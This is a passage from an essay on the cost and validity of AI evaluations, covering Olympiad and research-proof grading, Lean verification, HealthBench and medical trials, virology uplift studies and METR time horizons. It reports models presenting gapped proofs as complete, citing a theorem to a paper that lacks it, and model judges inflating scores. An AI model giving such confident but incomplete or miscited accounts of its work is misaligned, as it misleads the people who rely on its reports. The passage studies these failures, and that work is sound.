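is a whole number for every positive *n*. Row 2 of the triangle is 1, 2, 1, so for *n* = 2 the expression is (2 + 2^*k*)/3. This is a whole number when *k* is even (6/3, 18/3) and never when *k* is odd (4/3, 10/3). One line of arithmetic therefore rules out every odd *k*, and a contestant might guess that all the even ones work. The guess is correct. An answer key would give it full marks, although proving that every even *k* works for every *n* is the hard part of the problem.

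*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write full solutions, at a time when leading models were matching top human contestants in competitions that ask only for a number. The researchers gave 11 models the six USAMO problems, starting within hours of the problems' release so that no model could have trained on them. Each model wrote four solutions to each problem. Four experts, all former members of national Olympiad teams or finalists for a place on one, marked the solutions out of seven, with two assigned to each problem.

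The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini scored between 19% and 25%, and the other seven models scored below 5%. Those seven wrote 168 solutions, of which one earned full marks. Almost every solution was presented as complete. Common errors included calling an essential step "trivial" and assuming that a pattern found in a few small cases held in general.

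Some mistakes seemed to come from training on answer keys. Developers commonly train models to put a final answer in a box, where a program can find it. On the fifth problem, the model QwQ found that all even numbers satisfy the condition, but then reasoned that the answer had to be a single whole number and boxed "2".

Petrov and colleagues also tried to replace the experts with model judges. Each judge had the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a marked script. The table gives average marks out of 42 for five of the models:

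| Model tested | Experts | o3-mini as judge | Claude 3.7 as judge | o4-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 21.3 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |

With o3-mini as judge, QwQ came first of the 11 models and the model the experts ranked first came ninth. The o4-mini judge was much closer to the experts but gave OpenAI's models about 41% more points than it should have. All three judges are now old models. Even so, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) write in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* that checking such proofs still relies mainly on experts. They have built a tool that generates convincing false proofs for testing judges.

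Models' own proofs improved quickly. In July 2025, four months after the USAMO, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. People marked both models' full proofs, so answer keys cannot explain the rise from 30% to 83%, though the contest was a different one and the models were not yet public.

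### First Proof

School competitions had become too easy for the best models, so a group of mathematicians turned to their own research. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) proposed testing AI on questions that had come up naturally in mathematicians' work and that they had solved but not yet put online. The first round, in February 2026, was an informal trial of ten questions without official marking.

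Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the next test much more strictly in *First Proof Second Batch*. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, allowing 24 hours and no human help. Thirty specialists then met at Harvard for two days in June and refereed 39 anonymous solutions, with two or three referees for each. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A gap counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without needing to see the correction.

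ProofCouncil, a system from a mainly academic team, calls OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro many times and checks the results. It passed six of the ten problems. A technical fault prevented it from attempting a seventh, which explains why *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the best result as "six or seven". ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own passed five.

Four of the ten problems were yes-or-no questions. Judging from the referees' summaries, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro seems to have answered all four correctly, but the referees passed only two of its proofs. On a question about random processes, it cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, and the whole difficulty of the problem lay in that difference. The organisers thought a non-expert would have trouble spotting the error. On another problem, it cited a theorem that was essentially the statement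 it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but the paper doesn't contain it.

Referees complained more generally that AI solutions gave great detail on routine steps and too little on hard ones. This makes proofs laborious to check, because a referee can't judge a whole proof from a sample of its easy parts.

The third batch, in October, followed the same plan with five systems:

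| | Second batch, June 2026 | Third batch, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist referees | 30 | 30 |
| Length of the marking meeting | 2 days | 2 days |
| Problems solved by ProofCouncil | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Problems solved by OpenAI's model alone | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Cost of running ProofCouncil | $3,186 | $1,888 |
| Cost of running OpenAI's model alone | $117 | $36 |

If the referees worked eight-hour days, each meeting took about 480 hours of expert time, which in June was roughly 12 hours per solution. At the assumed wage of $100 an hour, the October marking would have cost about $9,600 per system, more than 250 times the cost of running GPT-6 Astra on all ten problems. The actual cost was lower because the referees received only modest research funding. The estimate leaves out the work of finding, solving and refereeing the problems beforehand.

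In October the organisers introduced negative marks for wrong solutions. If a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0, submitting a proof raises the expected score only when the proof is more likely right than wrong. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, a system from Anthropic, left five problems blank and solved three of the other five. Referees save a great deal of time when a system leaves a problem blank instead of submitting a wrong proof, but Siege may have been too cautious, since other systems solved the problems it skipped.

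*Continual Graph Memory* also illustrates how hard it is to reuse expert marking. It tested its own system on the October problems, but used a language model to compare the system's conclusions with the published answers. It states that this was not a review of the proofs.

Good mathematics requires adequate citation as well as correctness. First Proof (2026) reports that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten October solutions had adequate citations. In June, some solutions to a problem about Möbius bands copied the structure of a published proof, including its labels, without citing it. The referees still passed them because the mathematics was correct.

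### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which people can write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and from results already proved. If any step doesn't, Lean rejects the proof, so an author can't hide a gap with fluent prose or by calling a difficult step "standard". Anyone with the files can repeat the check at almost no cost.

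Machine checking removes most of the usual drawback of cheap grading. An optimiser can submit a million attempts, or train against the checker for months, and it will still learn to write valid proofs. A bug in the checker's kernel could let a false proof through, but people can run independently written checkers on the same files.

Most of Lean's errors are rejections of good proofs. Petrov and colleagues object that it rejects an otherwise sound proof over a small slip and makes poor use of models' ability to write ordinary mathematical prose. A rejection therefore shows only that the formal proof is incomplete.

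When checking proofs is cheap, an AI system can fail on most problems and still be useful. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reports that an AI agent writing proofs in Lean solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. If the agent had instead written 353 confident-sounding proofs in English, specialists would have needed more than 4,000 hours to find the nine good ones, at First Proof's rate of 12 hours per proof.

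The most famous result of this kind came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude produced a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers had been open since 1859. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) reports that within a day, dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own computers and several independent checkers had accepted it. The organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof, although no journal had refereed it.

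The same paper describes a less successful case. A reviewer had advised its author to formalise a proof in Lean before submitting it anywhere. The author spent months doing so, with AI agents writing most of the code, and found exactly where the argument failed. Translating a proof into formal code is the laborious part of machine-checked proof, and AI is reducing that labour.

### Checking the statement

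Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so if somebody forgets to specify "positive", 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample. Lean will then correctly accept a one-line disproof of the misstated theorem. An AI system that searches for anything Lean will accept is likely to find such a mistake.

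Plenty of people will read the statement of a problem as famous as the Riemann hypothesis, but obscure problems get less attention. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 open problems, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined them four days later in *On mass-produced math*. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

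That left about 216 results without a complete machine check. Refereeing them at 12 hours each would take roughly 2,600 hours, and probably more, since First Proof chooses problems with short solutions. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 to produce. Having specialists check one would cost about $1,200 at the assumed wage.

A correct proof of the right statement may still repeat someone else's idea. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) points out that current formal proof systems verify correctness but not novelty. A new and correct theorem may still be of little interest, and experts have to judge that too.

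### The medallists' objection

In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object to companies using those problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, mathematicians usually had to develop new ideas to solve a famous problem, and others then spent years simplifying and teaching those ideas. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false answers, announced before anyone has written them up properly, will damage this process.

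This is Goodhart's law applied to a whole discipline. Perfect grading doesn't help, because the problem is what gets graded. The medallists' case is weaker if AI proofs also contain new ideas, and some do. In First Proof's second batch, ProofCouncil solved the problem about random processes by a new method that impressed the referees and gave a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the human proof. But Abouzaid and colleagues admit that they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions, which they consider at least as important as proving things.

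In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have never fully digested, so they can rely on machine-checked ones too. That is a good reason to use the results, but it doesn't answer the complaint about using them as a benchmark.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich, gives the better reply. Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but points out that universities judge young mathematicians by their publication lists and departments count papers and citations. Doğan writes that it would be strange to spend decades rewarding output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Doğan mainly criticizes 25 of the most influential people in the field for missing the chance to call for a change in what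 mathematics rewards.

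## Medicine and biology: exam questions against trials with people

Medical advice helps only if the patient understands it and acts on it. To measure whether a model's advice helps, an evaluator needs a human uplift study, which compares how well people do with and without the model. Researchers have run several such studies in medicine and biology, where models had already done very well on cheaper tests.

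The cheapest test of medical ability is a multiple-choice licensing exam, since a program can mark the answers against a key. VentureBeat's *Just add humans* reports that GPT-4 could answer 90% of US licensing questions correctly as early as 2023. But the question writers had already done part of a doctor's work by identifying the relevant symptoms and describing them clearly.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is closer to a real consultation. It consists of 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the criteria for grading the replies. A model grades the replies against these criteria, much as in FrontierCode.

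Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public version of the test, explains the scoring with an example. A woman with type 2 diabetes is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles and low blood sugar. A reply earns 7 points for explaining how to monitor her safety, 6 for addressing her fear of needles, 5 for explaining why she needs insulin and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It loses 8 points for invented clinical information and 2 for being too technical. The score is the total divided by the 22 points available, so a reply that earns all 22 but loses 8 for invented information scores 14/22, or 64%.

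HealthBench has 48,562 criteria. If a physician needed one minute for each, grading a single model would take about 810 hours and cost about $81,000 at an assumed wage of $100 an hour. Using a model judge, Inspect Evals tested each model on 250 HealthBench conversations in about an hour.

OpenAI checked its judge, GPT-4.1, against 60,896 judgements by physicians. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) gives the judge's macro F1 score as 0.709. This measure averages how well a grader identifies the criteria that physicians consider met and those they consider unmet, with 1 being perfect. As with the Remote Labor Index, the plain agreement rate would be misleading, because a grader that always answered "met" would agree with the physicians 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

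A score of 0.709 is at least as high as physicians' agreement with each other. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a score of 0.672 when each physician is compared with the others, and 0.698 for a newer model judge. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Differences in strictness between physicians explain very little of this. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer test cases would help, but only slightly, because most of the disagreement was specific to individual cases and nothing the study measured could predict it.

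HealthBench scores also depend on which model judges the answers. OpenAI reported 60% for o3 and 35% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Inspect Evals used a cheaper judge and a smaller sample and got 50.5% and 38.7%, so the gap between the two models fell from 25 points to about 12. The smaller sample may explain some of the change, but anyone comparing HealthBench scores should first check that they come from the same judge.

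Physicians who answered the questions without AI scored 13%, far below the models. Their low score is probably due more to the rubric than to their ability. Completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria, and a busy doctor is unlikely to write a long reply covering everything another doctor might want.

### A dose a hundred times too high

The penalty for invented information works only if the judge notices the invention. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Rubrics Fail*. They took answers from o3 and had another model plant a single medical error in each, without reference to the rubric. Twelve reviewers, five of them doctors, checked 117 of the altered answers. In 80% of their reviews, they thought the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

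The rubrics often gave the altered answer the same score as the original. In one case, the altered answer recommended a dose 100 times too high, and its score barely changed. Physicians can list the facts a good answer needs, but not every false statement a bad one might contain. The rubrics did best when a criterion named a specific fact to check. Looking up claims in medical sources caught some of the errors the rubrics missed, but it also flagged unaltered answers.

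Farrow and colleagues found the same weakness in HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026 for clinical work such as consultations and documentation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 on its own, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it, although it also published the data. Before launching the product, OpenAI had doctors try it in 6,924 conversations during their everyday work. They rated 99.6% of the answers safe and accurate, which leaves about 28 that they didn't. This test measured only doctors' opinions of the answers, and members of the public may use a chatbot quite differently.

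### The Oxford trial

Andrew Bean, who led the review of benchmark validity described near the start, also led a trial of chatbots with 1,298 people in the UK, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Doctors had written ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and agreed on the right answers. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do, such as treat it at home or call an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine.

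The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| Control group | 47.0% | About 43% |

People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at deciding what to do, and worse at naming the condition. The control group named it 47.0% of the time and the chatbot group 34.5%, so the control group was about 36% more likely to do so. VentureBeat's figure of 76% probably confuses odds with probability.

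About half of the loss happened before the chatbot gave its diagnosis. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, roughly 30 points below the models' rate with the full scenario. One participant who was supposed to have gallstones didn't mention where the pain was or how often it came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. In the scenario about bleeding on the brain, one participant wrote that the headache had come on suddenly, and the chatbot told them to go to an emergency room. Another left that out, and GPT-4o recommended rest in a dark room. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, gives both conversations.

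The other 30 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. Chatbots often mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and participants couldn't tell which were good. More medical knowledge in the model would do little to reduce either loss.

In heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, objects that the 94.9% figure for models alone is somewhat misleading, because experienced people probably wrote the queries. Her objection is a good reason not to quote the figure as a chatbot's accuracy, but it also supports the trial's main point, since published medical scores usually come from equally well-written questions.

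### Simulated patients

Recruiting 1,298 people is slow, so Bean and colleagues also tested whether a language model could replace human participants. They told a model to play a patient, use everyday words and avoid using medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did.

Simulated patients didn't predict where real people would fail, so an evaluator can't correct for their optimism by subtracting a fixed amount, or use them to find the scenarios that people have trouble with. Exam questions didn't predict these failures either. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the models' exam scores were higher than the scores of people using the models. In some cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

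Simulated patients can still expose faults in the model. *KlinikeBench* (2026) has 333 simulated consultations in which a model must ask certain questions, take all the right steps and reach the correct diagnosis. The best diagnostic accuracy among 31 models was 90.7%, but no model completed more than 29.4% of the consultations in full. A model that doesn't ask a simulated patient the necessary questions probably won't ask a real one either. A good result is weaker evidence than a bad one, because real patients may misunderstand the questions or ignore the advice.

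### A trial in Kenyan clinics

Participants in the Oxford trial weren't ill. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested AI on patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most patients there. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to use a tool based on GPT-4o, which read their notes during the consultation and offered advice, and 51 to work without it. Together they treated 9,691 patients in the study.

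Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the estimated odds of failure were slightly lower in the AI group (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The tool might therefore have cut the odds of failure by almost half or raised them a little.

An expert review of 2,000 patient records was much more favourable. The odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 74% higher with AI, and the treatment plans were better too. Care may have improved in ways that a two-week follow-up was too short to detect, or clinical officers may have recorded good plans that made little difference to their patients. Like exam scores, expert ratings of the notes are a proxy for patients' health, though a better one.

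With so few failures, there was also little room for improvement. Deaths and hospital admissions matter more but are even rarer. Although the AI itself cost four cents per patient, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest effect on these outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients.

Basu (2026) notes that evidence from live care is still scarce and that the existing trials are narrow. Regulators may ask for more such evidence. *EvidenceAgentBench* cites a 2026 discussion paper in which the US Food and Drug Administration proposes testing medical devices as deployed, "and not the foundation model standing alone".

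### Virology: questions against a laboratory

In biology, evaluators worry instead that AI might help untrained people do dangerous work. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, contains questions about how to solve problems that come up in laboratory work. Each question has several possible answers, and a model must select all the correct ones and no others.

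*AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions from their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts on questions in their fields. SecureBio writes in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that it hadn't expected to find that models had begun to overtake experts a year earlier. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models and found that the best score on the text-only questions had more than quadrupled in under two and a half years.

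These results don't show whether a novice with a chatbot could do the work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) partly tested this by giving novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, so novices can get useful answers out of a chatbot, at least when given a well-defined question.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested people in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked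 alone on five tasks that stood in for parts of a virology procedure. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other measures looked better for AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They planned this analysis only after seeing how few people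 had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or more than 22,000 hours in total. At a hypothetical $20 an hour, their pay would come to about $450,000, not including staff, equipment or materials.

### Use in safety decisions

A virology benchmark is most useful for safety when the score is low, because a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to teach a novice much. A developer can't make this argument once models outscore experts. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter protections against weapons misuse because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

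Developers still report these benchmarks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) uses the 107 virology questions that don't need images and places its model among the best on "risk-relevant" knowledge. On a related test about human pathogens, all 13 models in the report scored between 48.3% and 61%, above the experts' 31%. A safety threshold set at expert level would therefore not distinguish between them. The test can still rank the models by knowledge, but it can't show which, if any, would help a novice enough to be dangerous.

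The laboratory trial is better evidence on that question. One of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, which had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design. Earlier hands-on trials, including one from Anthropic, were small or short. A developer could reasonably cite the new trial as evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't give the average novice a very large advantage. But Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case, and it provides little evidence about newer models.

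### Trials of superseded models

By the time the Oxford trial appeared in a journal in February 2026, OpenAI had phased out GPT-4o, the model the trial tested. OpenAI reports a HealthBench score of 32.0% for GPT-4o and 67.2% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. The Kenyan trial also used GPT-4o, and a journal accepted its paper almost 11 months after the last patient enrolled. In the laboratory trial, the models changed during the study itself. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before it ended and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended.

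This is a serious objection to using the trials' figures as estimates for current models, but a weaker one to the trials' explanations, because people will go on leaving out symptoms whatever model they use. A better chatbot could ask about those symptoms, and an OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the earlier version. Such questions might draw out much of what the Oxford participants left out, but they wouldn't necessarily help people recognise the right suggestion among several. That needs testing, because it can't be determined from OpenAI's internal data on follow-up questions.

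Repeating a trial should be cheaper than running the first one. The Oxford scenarios and their agreed answers already exist, so F in the opening cost formula is largely paid, and a new round mainly needs new participants. Preprints also shorten the wait for publication. Even so, trials would not keep pace with companies that release models every few months, so evaluators will probably have to run them only on occasional models and use cheap tests in between. The Oxford results are discouraging for this approach, because none of the cheap tests Bean and colleagues tried could predict the failures.

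### What a null result leaves open

The laboratory trial found no significant effect, but it did not rule out an effect. Given the internet group's 6.6% success rate, the confidence interval is consistent with a true success rate with AI of anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, so even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

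A standard calculation shows that the researchers would need about 320 people in each group, over four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%. At the same attendance and hypothetical wage, participants' pay would rise to about $1.9 million. Counting intermediate steps is a much cheaper way to get more information from each person, and it was probably the most useful part of the study. But progress through the steps doesn't guarantee success, just as better notes in Kenya weren't shown to make patients healthier.

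The result may also reflect the participants more than the models. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More skilled users might have got more help from the models. But participants had four hours of training in using AI, and those who used it more weren't noticeably more successful at cell culture. Models also gave wrong answers on one of the more demanding tasks, which was probably not the participants' fault.

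How much this objection matters depends on what the trial is used to decide. A health service choosing a chatbot for the public needs to know how ordinary people will fare with it, so the result should include their mistakes. Bean told the New York Times that the burden shouldn't necessarily fall on users to craft the perfect question. A developer worried about misuse also has to consider the most capable and determined users, and a trial of average novices can't show that a model wouldn't help those users.

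## Long tasks: the rising price of tests that still discriminate

METR compares models by their time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no upper limit, so one scale can cover models that manage a few seconds' work and models that manage a day's. To keep using the scale, METR has to add longer tasks as models improve and find out how long each one takes a person.

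### From success rates to hours

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity:

1. Skilled contractors attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs four hours and another nine, the task counts as √(4 × 9) = 6 hours.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
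3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The time horizon is the point at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time, which we can write as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, h the model's time horizon and b how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is two hours and b is 1. The model then has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. This is the formula behind Arena's ratings, with tasks in place of rival models.

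A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and agents usually finish them much faster. The agent's 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and its chances vary widely from task to task. When GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, it always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from METR's contractors, who start without knowing the project, so an employee who knows the code would probably be quicker.

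Without data on how long tasks take people, METR could report that a model solved 70% of the tasks, but not how long those tasks were. Errors in these times therefore carry over into the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for such errors. Taking account of failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time hardly changed, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't alter how fast the horizons grow.

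However, a tenfold increase in how long tasks take humans doesn't always make them harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a developer than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

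### The suite runs out of hard tasks

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31, one fewer than before, and the other times are estimates. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, mostly because the tasks had changed.

The extra tasks didn't keep the estimates precise for long. The table gives figures from *Time Horizon 1.1*, and for Claude Opus 4.6 from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*:

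| Model | Estimated horizon | Confidence interval | Upper limit divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

A model that solves nearly every task provides little evidence of where it would start to fail. Suppose all 31 long tasks took eight hours and b is 1. A model with a 60-hour horizon should solve about 27 of them, and one with a 120-hour horizon about 29, so doubling the horizon adds only about two solved tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes an interview in which METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have moved Opus 4.6's estimated horizon, then 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20.

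Small choices in the analysis also matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models. That probably explains why Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 14.5 hours to about 12. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### What longer tasks cost

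Short tasks can't replace long ones for telling strong models apart, although adding thousands of them would be cheaper. With b at 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon should solve 99.2% of six-minute tasks, and one with a 24-hour horizon should solve 99.6%. A handful of broken tasks would hide that difference. On 12-hour tasks, the same two models should score 50% and 67%.

A useful task has to be about as long as the model's horizon, so the cost of timing people on it doubles whenever the horizon does. *Time Horizon 1.1* found that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, timing people on one useful task becomes about seven times as expensive each year, even if wages don't change.

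Lee reports that METR pays its contractors at least $50 an hour. At that wage, two successful attempts at each of 50 tasks would cost:

| Length of each task | Hours of human work | Cost at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 200 | $10,000 |
| 8 hours | 800 | $40,000 |
| 32 hours | 3,200 | $160,000 |
| 160 hours | 16,000 | $800,000 |

The 32-hour tasks could cost more than a million dollars. Specialists charge more than the minimum, and METR also has to pay for failed attempts, which don't produce a completion time to include in the average. At $150 an hour, with half the attempts failing after the full 32 hours, the attempts alone would cost $960,000, not counting the cost of writing and checking the tasks. Money may not be enough to recruit people for longer tests, since Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to do a 160-hour test.

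These costs belong to F in the opening formula, so METR can spread them over every model it tests, but only until the tasks become too easy. For each new model, METR staff also need at least a week or two to set it up, make about 1,000 runs and check them for cheating.

### The November 2026 update

METR extended the suite again in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of their report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

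The update also includes work that a program can't score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers grade them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, though the newest models did better than those of a year ago. Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while earlier models had been "clearly below" it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these also test judgment, but METR has to pay experts to grade every new model.

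Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the familiar time-horizon chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do at work. Naam compares data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's results using an index of other benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times Google's.

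The direction of this gap is plausible. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original suite, and METR's SWE-bench study found a sevenfold difference when maintainers judged the work instead of tests. The size of the gap is much less certain, because Naam's comparison uses extrapolations rather than METR's measurements, and an 80% horizon is very sensitive to impossible tasks. If a quarter of employees' requests were impossible, no model could reach 80% on requests of any length.

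### Progress per dollar

METR has also tried a measure that doesn't need new human baselines. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to make quick gains and then stall, so they achieve more than a person below that budget and less above it.

For example, suppose a person can make a program 1% faster for every $2,500 spent. The agent's figures below are invented:

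| Budget | Person's improvement | Agent's improvement |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| $10,000 | 4.0% | 1.5% |

This agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000.

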